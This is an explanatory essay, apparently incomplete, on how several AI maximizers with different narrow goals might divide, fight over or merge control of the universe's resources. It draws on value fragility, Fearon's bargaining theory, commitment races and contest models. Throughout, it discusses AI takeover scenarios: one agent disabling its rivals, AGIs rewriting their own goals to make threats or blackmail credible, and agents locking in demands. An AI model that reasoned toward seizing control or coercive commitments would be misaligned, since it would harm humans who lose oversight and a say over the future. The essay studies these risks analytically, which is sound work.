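# What results when many competing optimizers divide resources between them

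## The question: a universe of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary agent that wants only paperclips. If it controlled the universe, it would turn everything into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and it has since become shorthand for any very capable agent whose goal takes no account of human beings. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren observes that the older literature on advanced AI nearly always assumes a single agent of this sort. A less familiar question is what would happen if there were many such agents, each with a different goal and none able to overrule the rest.

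The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this question in his August 2024 essay *Value fragility and AI takeover*. Suppose a person already accepts that an agent with values somewhat different from hers would, once in charge, create a world no better for her than a paperclip maximizer would. She should then see a group of such agents as a group of maximizers, one for paperclips, one for staples, one for thumb-tacks and so on. The universe they create together will plausibly contain some mixture of these things, plus whatever infrastructure maintains the arrangement among the agents. If she values none of it, the mixture is no better to her than paperclips alone.

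Carlsmith offers this as a picture to test, and it combines two questions that are better kept separate. The factual question is what the agents would do with the resources and with each other. The evaluative question is what the resulting world would be worth, and to whom. Someone can expect the agents to divide up the universe and still find the result worth something, perhaps because she likes variety for its own sake. Someone else can agree that a universe of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks is worthless but doubt that the agents would ever settle down to make one.

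### Optimizers and their goals

An optimizer, or maximizer, is an agent that chooses whatever it expects will produce the most of what it values, on average. Given a choice between a factory certain to make a million paperclips and one with a 50% chance of making three million and otherwise none, a paperclip maximizer picks the second, because it makes 1.5 million on average. A goal is narrow if it concerns only one kind of thing, such as paperclips. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. For a paperclip maximizer, this can be the number of paperclips, so a world with ten paperclips scores ten.

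Goals also differ in how much they gain from further resources. Under a linear goal, twice the resources are worth twice as much. The paperclip count is linear if each additional tonne of metal yields the same number of clips. Limited resources nearly satisfy a bounded goal, so more add little. Carlsmith contrasts the goal of maximizing paperclips with the goal of making at least one, which requires only a single piece of wire. He also describes a less extreme agent, which gets 99 per cent of the utility available to it from a very small amount of resources and wants the galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. Offered half of the universe for certain or a coin toss for the whole, the linear maximizer is indifferent, but this agent strongly prefers the certain half, because losing the toss would leave it with almost nothing it cares about.

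The paperclip example therefore depends on more assumptions than it seems to. Carlsmith lists several: that the agent's values are linear in resources, that it cares about all future times equally and without limit, that its values have one component where human values have many, and that it wants one structure repeated. An agent could be very powerful and quite foreign to humans without any of these features. A universe of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks results when every agent has all of them.

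### One ruler or several

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein define the usual terms for how many agents are in charge. An outcome is unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar when several do so through cooperative or hostile interactions. For present purposes, the difference is who holds lasting power. In a unipolar outcome, one agent controls everything that matters, for example a machine whose plans nobody else can obstruct. In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold lasting power and none controls the rest, for example three agents that each hold a cluster of stars and can keep the other two out.

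Not all writers require a multipolar scenario to last. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* counts any scenario in which no single agent takes over the world. Benjamin Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, allows that a world in which several agents each control some resources might persist or might turn into something else, but he thinks rule by a single agent is overwhelmingly likely to be stable once it exists. The number of agents also matters, because three maximizers can negotiate, but it is much less clear what a billion would do. Beren distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe directly, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many, where the tools of economics and evolutionary theory fit better.

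Bostrom calls a unipolar order a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including who gets which territory. A dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or, because Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, a population whose members all share the same basic values. He adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing separate ends, as a liberal state does.

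### Value fragility

The pessimism in the office-supplies passage comes from a claim about single agents. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He held that human value has many dimensions and that losing just one can ruin the whole. In his best-known example, a mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. In another, a mind keeps the feelings people prize, such as the feeling of having helped a friend, but doesn't care whether anyone was actually helped.

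Carlsmith generalizes this to any two agents, human or otherwise. His value fragility claim is that if the values of two agents, A and B, differ slightly on reflection, then by default we should expect a future that someone optimizes very intensely for A's values to be quite low in value by B's. An agent's values "on reflection" are the consistent values it would endorse after some idealized process of thinking things through. Carlsmith admits that this notion has serious problems, and he suggests a version that compares any two slightly different value systems, whether or not their owners have reflected.

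Carlsmith's earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), gives the best argument he knows for why a slight difference does so much damage. It draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. Suppose a true utility function and a slightly wrong one agree fairly well over the familiar range of cases. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two no longer agree. Learning that an outcome scores as high as possible on the wrong function then gives us no information about its true score, so the best guess is the average true score across the whole space. That average is close to zero for anyone who finds a random arrangement of matter and energy worthless. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement fails, and he has not found a satisfactory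 one.

How intensely a goal is pursued matters more for some pairs of goals than for others. Human values and paperclips are so far apart that even a half-hearted pursuit of either produces little of the other. Total utilitarianism (make the sum of happiness as large as possible) and average utilitarianism (make the average as high as possible) are much closer, and in everyday life their adherents recommend mostly the same things, such as curing painful diseases. Their recommendations diverge only when the search reaches remote possibilities, where total utilitarians would add any number of modestly happy people and average utilitarians would prefer a few ecstatic ones. Carlsmith worries that constant use of the paperclip maximizer as an example makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because a paperclip maximizer differs from a human being far more than "slightly".

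Fragility is also a relation between value systems, so "worth little" always means worth little to someone. Carlsmith points out that some of his own friends would be content with endless bliss, or with a life of pleasant illusions, which Yudkowsky uses as examples of ruined futures. If they would still say so on reflection, they and Yudkowsky are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to each other. Yudkowsky had anticipated a broader complaint, that it is provincial to judge a galaxy of strange beings by human taste when those beings find great value in their own pursuits. He replied that he would welcome such a galaxy, and that welcoming it is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer does not share. That answers the complaint only for people who hold this value, since a staple maximizer would value the same galaxy only for its staples.

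### From one agent to many

Multipolar value fragility extends the claim to many agents. It concerns an agent A and a large set of other agents, numbered 1 to n, all with values on reflection that differ at least slightly. If agents 1 to n optimize intensely for their own values in a multipolar future, we should expect that future, by default, to have very little value by A's standards. Carlsmith is explicit that A's values hold none of the power. How A would feel about a world in which they held a small part is a separate question. The only consolation for A here is that power remains spread among the others.

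He sees two ways to extend the claim about one agent to many agents. One is that the agents might merge. Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently intelligent agents with conflicting goals can probably end up behaving like one combined agent. If they do, the original claim also covers a group of foreign optimizers, because the group behaves like a single foreign optimizer.

The other goes through division, and this is where the staples and thumb-tacks belong. Each agent takes a portion of the resources and optimizes there as hard as a sole ruler would have done everywhere. A little arithmetic, which Carlsmith leaves implicit, shows what the argument assumes. Let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be the shares of the universe that the agents hold, adding up to 1, and let v₁, v₂, … vₙ be what the universe would be worth to the outsider A if each agent in turn had all of it. If worth simply adds up from region to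 region, the divided universe is worth

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ.

This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the largest v, and if every v is close to zero, so is the total, however many agents there are. The argument depends on the assumption that worth adds up in this way. Someone who values the contrast between regions, or who thinks the tenth galaxy of staples is worth less than the first, has a reason to reject the formula even if she accepts every number in it.

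Carlsmith does not think either route is secure. The claim that many agents will act as one is partly a prediction about real events, and he says it needs its own evidence. He also asks whether lasting multipolarity would, by default, lead to division, with each agent keeping to its own backyard. He reports that many people find the multipolar claim much less plausible than the unipolar one, and he tries to work out why.

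They may think that one of many agents is more likely to share their values. That may be true, but the claim applies only where no agent shares them, and an exact match is improbable even among many agents. Or they may think that competition keeps each agent to, say, 90 per cent of its potential utility, short of the extreme 99.9999 per cent at which values diverge. Carlsmith cannot find a convincing example of this. The most an agent can get always depends on its options, and an agent confined to one galaxy may optimize it as intensely as it would have optimized all of them.

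The intuition he finds most worth pursuing is that agents in a multipolar world interact instead of keeping to their own regions, and that the friction between them produces something healthier, as it might in an ecosystem. He does not see why the result should be better by the standards of an outsider whom none of the agents cares about, and he invites readers who hold the intuition to explain why. If they are right about the friction, though, the weighted average above describes the wrong world, because it assumes that a single agent, working alone, shapes each region. The evaluative argument therefore depends on the forecast that agents will keep to their own regions.

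### Uniform up close, varied from afar

If the forecast is right and the agents divide the universe, each agent's part will be uniform but different from the others. Whether the result is monotonous depends on the scale. Suppose three maximizers each hold a region a thousand light-years across. A traveller who starts in the middle of the paperclip region will spend centuries passing nothing but paperclips and the machinery that makes them, while a map of the whole will show three different regions. A larger universe divided among the same three agents would have larger regions but no more variety, because each agent's narrow goal leads it to make only one kind of thing.

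Each patch would be uniform because most maximizers don't value novelty in itself. On Yudkowsky's account, an optimizer explores while exploring is likely to turn up a better method, then spends the rest of its time repeating the best one it has found. The human appetite for novelty evolved, and he sees no reason to expect it in minds with other origins. Variation alone would not make a patch valuable either. Carlsmith mentions the digits of pi and ever-changing static, which don't repeat, but few people would want a galaxy filled with them.

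The number of rulers therefore does not determine how varied the world is. Bostrom's singleton might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that served its goals, while two agents with the same goal could divide the universe and fill both halves with identical staples. The quantities also do not determine the arrangement. A third each of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks could lie in three vast blocks or alternate one by one in every cubic metre, and the sum above would be the same.

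### What else the agents might do

Division has at least three rivals as a forecast.

- In a division, each agent controls its own part of the resources and optimizes there alone; Beren calls a deal to share the universe in proportion to relative power "an obvious equilibrium solution".
- In a conquest by one, a single agent permanently disables the others before they can defend themselves, which is the danger that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model, and the universe fills with one product after all.
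- In a merger, the agents hand their resources to one successor that pursues a combination of their goals and makes paperclips and staples alike.
- In competition without end, nobody wins and no agreement holds, so the agents go on spending resources on their rivalry, and the pressure of it may change what they want or replace them with agents that want something else.

One of these outcomes can lead to another. A division may last only until one party finds a better weapon, and a long competition may leave the parties exhausted enough to make a deal. Writers also disagree about whether several agents would hold power long enough to face the choice. In 2005 Bostrom thought an eventual singleton more likely than not, whereas Beren, writing in 2026, finds the conditions for one quite constraining and sees weak circumstantial evidence that they won't be met.

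The distinction between one ruler and several is also less sharp than it sounds. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a single moral code that everyone has reason to obey and help enforce, or a machine that only guarantees security in the background. An unbreakable treaty among paperclip, staple and thumb-tack maximizers might meet his definition, even though each would still fill its own region with its own product.

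## Why maximizers might divide resources instead of fighting

Two maximizers with different narrow goals seem to have reason to fight. Matter that becomes pencils can't become paperclips, and neither agent cares whether the other survives. Some writers on AI risk conclude that many such agents would all fight one another until only one goal was left. They apply the argument even to successive versions of the same machine. If one version wants red paperclips and the next wants blue ones, each stands to get nothing from the universe the other would make, so the older version has reason to strike before the newer one becomes more powerful. On this view, alliances would be brief, because every ally plans to destroy the rest and the first to turn on its partners gains an edge.

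Maximizers might divide resources because fighting destroys things both sides could have used. According to a reader's comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a large share of social scientists think war usually consumes more resources and carries more risk than trade, provided the parties are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. On this view, it makes little difference what the parties value. A pencil maximizer doesn't value paperclips, but it will want any deal with a paperclip maximizer that leaves it with more pencils than a war would.

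### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states with rational leaders ever fight. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, so whatever the war decides, both would have done better to agree on the same result without it. Fearon therefore argued that war being sometimes worth fighting is not enough to explain it, and that an explanation has to show what keeps the two sides from such an agreement.

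Suppose that A and B both have linear goals and that A would win a war with probability 0.7. The war would destroy 20% of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. If they fight, A can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original resources, and B can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These shares add up to 0.80, whereas a peaceful split divides all of the resources. Any split that gives A more than 0.56 and less than 0.76 is therefore better for both than war. If A gets 0.66, for example, each gets 0.10 more than it could expect from fighting.

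Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so its width is d. Fearon himself counts each side's loss from war separately, as c_A and c_B, and gets a range from p − c_A to p + c_B. In the case above, the two losses are 0.14 and 0.06. His example is two people dividing $100 who can instead pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Each expects to net $30 from the fight, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

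This derivation doesn't depend on what the agents make, so the numbers are the same for paperclips and pencils as for red and blue paperclips. They are much the same for ten agents as for two, because the chances of winning still add up to 1. Together, the agents would expect to end up with 80% of the resources after a war of all against all, and 100% if they kept the peace. The battle-royale argument wrongly treats anything less than everything as defeat. A linear maximizer with 66% of the universe gets 66% of what it wanted, which is more than the 56% it would expect from fighting.

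The argument is weaker if the range is narrow. If a war between very capable agents destroyed only a millionth of the universe, the range would be a millionth of the universe wide. A bargain better than war would still exist, but a very small disagreement about the odds could keep the agents from finding it. The proof also assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the stakes divide finely, and that neither side prefers a gamble to receiving its average result for certain. Fearon finds these assumptions mild for states, but he argues that private information and the inability to make binding promises can still keep rational parties from a bargain. He considers a third obstacle, indivisible stakes, logically sound but less convincing.

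*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) asks Fearon's question about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can do most of what people can do or more. It calls a conflict costly when all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. A very capable agent has ways around Fearon's obstacles that no state has, and much of the disagreement about maximizers is about how well they would work.

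### Hidden strength

Suppose B has a weapon A doesn't know about, and therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.3. War would destroy a fifth of the resources, so B now wants at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of them. A, which still puts its own chance at 0.7, wants at least 0.56. The demands add up to 1.04, so no split can meet both. With this level of destruction, the bargaining range disappears once the chances the two sides give themselves add up to more than 1.25.

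Fearon holds that two fully rational agents with the same information would arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Both would gain from sharing what they know and agreeing on an estimate, but each can also get a better deal by looking strong. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.75 probability that B is weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, and a 0.25 probability that B is strong, with a 0.5 chance. A strong B would refuse any share below 0.40, so if A claims 0.60 of the resources, B will accept whether it is weak or strong. If A claims just under 0.76, a weak B will accept but a strong one will fight, in which case A can expect 0.40. The larger claim gives A an average of about 0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.67, which is more than 0.60, so a rational A makes it despite the 0.25 chance of war.

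A can't learn how strong B is just by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be strong. B could back its claim with a costly act, such as mobilizing troops. Fearon points out that the acts most likely to convince A are often those that create a real risk of war, because a bluffer would be reluctant to take them.

His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. The Japanese government was willing to compromise but could not use what it knew to get better terms. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced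 its chance of winning.

Software agents could let others inspect them. If they can prove how strong they are, the strongest has good reason to do so. Others can then infer that any agent that stays silent is not the strongest, which gives the next strongest a reason to come forward, and so on down the line. This reasoning fails when the proof would also expose a vulnerability. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the agents could then copy themselves, let the copies examine one another, and have the copies report back only what a bargain requires. Or an agent could disclose its secrets on condition that the other side first binds itself not to exploit them. The two could then hold a lottery that uses up no resources and gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a fight. According to Clifton and colleagues, agents that can disclose and commit in this way always have an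 efficient outcome available.

Inspection may not be feasible. Clifton and colleagues note that a complex civilization's willingness to fight may have no short description, so its rivals might be able to learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations of what that civilization would do in many imagined crises. The rivals would also need to know that they had simulated the real civilization and not a stand-in built to deceive them.

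### Promises that nobody enforces

Two agents can know everything about each other and still fight. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because killing the other gunslinger ends those dealings.

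The gunslingers' problem depends on how much an attacker gains by surprise. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if it struck first, but only 0.5 if B did. If any war destroys a fifth of the resources, a surprise attack is worth 0.72 of the original total to A and 0.40 to B. These add up to 1.12, so every split leaves at least one of them better off attacking. Fearon doubts that states have often faced a temptation this extreme. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a smaller first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of workable bargains and makes the other obstacles worse. Between agents in different star systems, the advantage would depend on distance and on the balance between attack and defence.

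Unequal growth can cause war even where surprise brings no advantage. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A will soon be able to win nine wars in ten. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the resources for good. If it waits, war will be worth only 0.08 to it, and A will be able to demand nearly everything else. A can promise to keep to an even split, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Even if A gave B the whole universe until then, B would do better to fight now unless that period made up more than about a third of everything B cares about. Fearon stresses that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. He adds that A has a reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, if it can, since this may prevent B's attack.

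Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves in ways that states cannot. The simplest idealized case is a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, cite a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two players who submit it will cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally gain by cheating whatever the other did, and neither can gain by submitting something else. Clifton and colleagues mention a more thorough method, in which the parties together build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that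 an AGI might rewrite its own utility function to make its promises credible, as long as others could see at least part of the result. For example, a rising A could make itself want to keep the even split.

Agents may lack the time and skill these methods require. Clifton and colleagues worry most about the early period, when several AGIs are gaining power at once. An agent that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall fatally behind one that doesn't. The ability to start a destructive war might also arrive well before the ability to examine a rival or build a treaty-keeping successor, in which case the first AGIs would handle these problems little better than people do. A partial improvement could even do harm, because an agent that can make its promises credible can also make its threats credible. Miller and colleagues list threats and blackmail among the reasons an AGI might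 have to alter its own goals. Clifton and colleagues think more credible commitments could lead agents to threaten more often, with more losses overall when they carry out the threats.

### Stakes and goals that resist division

Even when rivals can't split something, they can avoid fighting over it by taking turns, paying each other or drawing lots. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Nobody proposed that the candidates take turns, but Fearon argues that they could have in principle, and that custom and domestic politics ruled it out. States have traded territory for money, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a fight. Fearon's argument applies with more force to maximizers, because matter and energy can be divided very finely and a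 paperclip maximizer has no national pride to stop it from selling a star.

A lottery for something indivisible also needs a way to enforce the result. Clifton and colleagues imagine two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser has no reason to give up the site peacefully unless an earlier commitment binds it. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem rather than a separate explanation of war.

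Even when a resource can be divided, though, its value to an agent may not be proportional to the agent's share. Suppose an agent wants as many pairs of paperclips as possible and counts every pairing of one clip with another. Twice as many clips make about four times as many pairs, so value rises with the square of the agent's share, and half of the universe is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. If A and B both have goals like this, the winner of the war described earlier keeps 0.8 of the resources, worth 0.64. The war is worth 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448 to A and 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192 to B. To match that in peace, A would need a share of about 0.67 and B a share of about 0.44, which add up to more than the whole, so no split can give both agents as much as they expect from war.

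The table compares this case with linear goals and with goals whose value rises as the square root of the share, so each additional galaxy adds less value than the one before.

| Value of a share s | Worth of war to A and B | Shares A and B need | A's share in splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.448 and 0.192 | 0.67 and 0.44 | none |
| s | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
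| √s | 0.63 and 0.27 | 0.39 and 0.07 | 0.39 to 0.93 |

Diminishing returns widen the range of splits that both sides prefer to war, and some such splits exist even when war destroys nothing. An agent with a strongly bounded goal will accept almost any secure share. Fearon assumed that neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain, but agents with the squared goal do prefer the gamble. He compared leaders with such preferences to compulsive gamblers, who will go on accepting bets until they have lost the state, and he doubted that there had been many. Human history is a poor guide to how many artificial agents would have these preferences. Even these agents would divide the resources if war were destructive enough. With the same odds, a split acceptable to both appears once war destroys more than about 28% of the resources.

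Spite can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Clifton and colleagues point out that if an agent values another's losses, those losses offset some of what it loses by fighting. A pure paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem because its utility doesn't depend on how many staples exist, so in this respect it is easier to bargain with than many people.

Agents with squared goals can still avoid war by drawing lots for the whole universe, with each agent's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. The lottery is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, far more than fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a similar example, in which two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory instruct their representatives to accept a lottery at the odds of victory. As with the holy site, the loser must be unable to go back on the result, because if B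 lost the draw it would have nothing and could still expect 0.192 from a war. Unlike a division of resources, the lottery leaves one agent with everything, so the universe ends up as uniform as it would after a conquest.

### Which split?

Even with full information and binding promises, A and B have to choose one split from a range of infinitely many. A prefers 0.75 and B prefers 0.57, and both sides would do better under either split than in a war. Clifton and colleagues therefore add miscoordination to Fearon's list of obstacles. In miscoordination, each side holds out for a bargain the other has already ruled out.

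*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that choose entirely by expected consequences might end up fighting. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand if it expects fighting to be worse, no matter how the demand came about. Its rival therefore gains by making an irrevocable demand first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both do so without seeing the other do it, they crash. Kokotajlo argues that being first depends less on clock time than on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits. Each has a reason to commit while it still knows little, although both would be better off if they learned more before deciding.

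He imagines two AGIs that each decide, early on and separately, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and go to war. Both solutions are serious proposals for a fair bargain. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

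Bargaining rules can disagree badly. Suppose that both agents get nothing without a deal, that A's value is proportional to its share of the universe, and that B's is too until B has half, after which more adds nothing. Nash's rule gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A two-thirds and B one-third, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum value. If A has committed itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to Nash's, their claims add up to seven-sixths of the universe.

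When both goals are linear, the two rules agree. In the case with the 0.7 odds, each gives A 0.66, which splits what peace saves equally. But Beren suggests dividing resources in proportion to relative power, which would give A 0.70 if the odds of victory measure power. If A insists on 0.70 and B on 0.34, their claims add up to 4% more than the total, and if both have committed to fighting over the difference, they will lose 20%. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out more generally that agents can fail to cooperate because they have different ideas of fairness, even when everyone's payoffs are fully transparent.

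In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied whether learning programs cooperate when they can settle on different rules for choosing an outcome. In one of their games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same. Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. A rule that maximizes the total picks Bach, a rule that favours the worse-off player picks Stravinsky, and a rule that maximizes the product of the payoffs picks a coin toss between the two. Learning methods that usually produce cooperation failed in games like this one when the players could settle on different rules. Programs that could switch between rules cooperated significantly more, but a program that cooperates with a wider range of partners is also easier to exploit.

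Kokotajlo argues, while presenting his claims as weakly held, that even a superintelligent agent might not see the crash coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it is wise enough to foresee the result. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues instead that agents have no need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can make its punishments gradual. If two agents each claim 51% of a pie and punish each other in small steps for the overlap, both still end up with 47%. A few days later the author conceded a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to lose nothing by yielding to a rival that committed irrevocably before it could have foreseen that anyone would yield. If agents reason this way, they again have a reason to commit early.

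Making commitments revocable may not be enough either. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed. But a rival that knew of the promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer not to make it.

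DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a remedy for clashing demands that doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair. In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. Without an agreement, both get nothing. The assistants can read each other's code, but each expects the other to give way, so both submit a flat demand for their favourite slot and no meeting takes place. The remedy is a program that makes its usual demand but includes a fallback. If the demands clash and both programs specify the same improvement over having no meeting, such as the third slot, they carry it out.

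DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent will want a fallback that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. For the agents that claimed 0.70 and 0.34, full concession would give A 0.66 and B 0.30, so the clash would waste 4% of the universe instead of 20%. The assumptions are demanding, because the agents must read each other's programs exactly and each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The result also guarantees only a minimum, and the agents may still fail to agree on anything better.

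For maximizers with linear goals, Fearon's argument proves that some division is better than war whenever war would destroy anything, but not that the agents will find such a division or adopt the same one. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, observes that an equilibrium works as a self-enforcing contract if each agent believes that the others are playing the same equilibrium. Knowing that every split in a range of splits is better than war gives the agents no reason to expect one over another.

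## Whether a division lasts: models of attack, defence and distance

Suppose the maximizers have found a split they all accept. If no higher authority enforces it, each one has to keep guarding its share, and the metal it uses for weapons can't be made into paperclips. Guarding might use up most of what the maximizers saved by not fighting, and one of them might still find a way to take everything.

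Economists describe such rivalries with a contest success function, a formula that converts what each side spends on fighting into its chance of winning. In a widely used version with N agents, agent i spends fᵢ and wins

fᵢᵐ / (f₁ᵐ + f₂ᵐ + … + f_Nᵐ).

The exponent m, called decisiveness, determines how much outspending a rival raises the chance of winning. If A spends twice as much as B, A's chance of winning is about 52% at m = 0.1, two-thirds at m = 1, four-fifths at m = 2 and nearly 100% at m = 10. These numbers can also represent A's share of a prize that the contestants split. An agent with a linear goal is indifferent between a percentage of the prize and the same percentage chance of winning all of it.

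### What it costs to stay armed

Suppose N equal agents each have one unit of resources a year. Each spends a fraction f on fighting and uses the rest to refine metal, which any of them can turn into its own product. Suppose also that all of this metal forms a common pool that the agents fight over, and that the formula above sets each agent's share.

An agent that moves a small amount x from refining to fighting shrinks the pool by x. Since it would have received 1/N of that metal, it loses x/N. In return, its share of the pool rises by m(N − 1)x/(N²f). The pool contains N(1 − f), so the extra share is worth m(N − 1)(1 − f)x/(Nf). Agents keep arming until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

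f = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

The table shows the part of its resources that each agent spends on fighting.

| Number of agents | m = 0.1 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 47% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.5% |

Every agent spends the same amount on arms, so each gets 1/N of the pool, the same share it would get if they all disarmed. But an agent that disarmed alone would get nothing.

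Arming also weakens the case for peace. The bargaining range is calculated as if a peaceful split left all the resources intact, but two agents who stay armed at m = 1 lose half of theirs every year. Each ends up with a quarter of what the two could have produced together. If one war would settle the matter for good and destroy only a fifth of the resources, each could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of that total. Agents in this position therefore need to agree on weapons as well as territory.

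The calculation assumes that the agents are equally good at refining and at fighting, that they choose their spending at the same time without making deals, and that fighting destroys nothing. It also assumes that every agent can reach every other agent's metal, which is plausible for two neighbours but not for a hundred agents spread across a galaxy.

Relaxing that last assumption changes the result most. Suppose a fraction q of each agent's output is safe from the others and only the rest goes into the pool. At m = 1, the share of resources spent on fighting falls to (1 − q)(N − 1)/N. With 90% of output safe, that share is 5% for two agents, 9% for ten, and no more than 10% even for a billion. A large number of agents makes an armed division ruinous only if most of what they own is within reach of the others.

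### When anarchy breaks down

The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) when an arrangement like this can last. He uses "anarchy" for any system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples, reprinted under the same title in Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2009), include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners who defended their claims in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals that fight over females. He argues that such rivals can settle into a stable order, so anarchy is not chaos, but that the order is fragile. It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

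The decisiveness of a contest, m, determines whether a small lead grows or shrinks. Suppose that A starts with 10% more resources than B, that each spends the same fraction of its resources on fighting, and that the contest redivides all resources each round. If A had r times as much as B before a round, it has rᵐ times as much afterwards. At m = 2, the ratio grows from 1.1 to 1.21 and then to 1.46, and after six rounds A has more than 400 times as much as B. At m = 0.5, A's lead shrinks to almost nothing over the same six rounds.

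The income condition limits how many agents can coexist. In the model with a common pool, each agent keeps 1/(1 + m(N − 1)) of what it could have produced in a disarmed world. At m = 0.5, that is a fifth for each of nine agents and less for each of ten. Agents need some income to maintain their mines, factories and computers, which wear out. If maintenance takes a fifth of what each agent could have produced, a tenth equal agent would push them all below the minimum, and at least one would fail.

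Hirshleifer says anarchy can be replaced by hierarchy or by amorphy. In a hierarchy, some participants gain control over others. For maximizers, the extreme case is a single ruler. In amorphy, nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move. Fish in the open sea live this way, because their food moves about too much to be worth defending. Among maximizers, amorphy would mean that each agent turned whatever it reached into its own product before another agent arrived. The result would still contain paperclips and staples, but mixed together instead of in separate regions.

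### Striking before the others can defend

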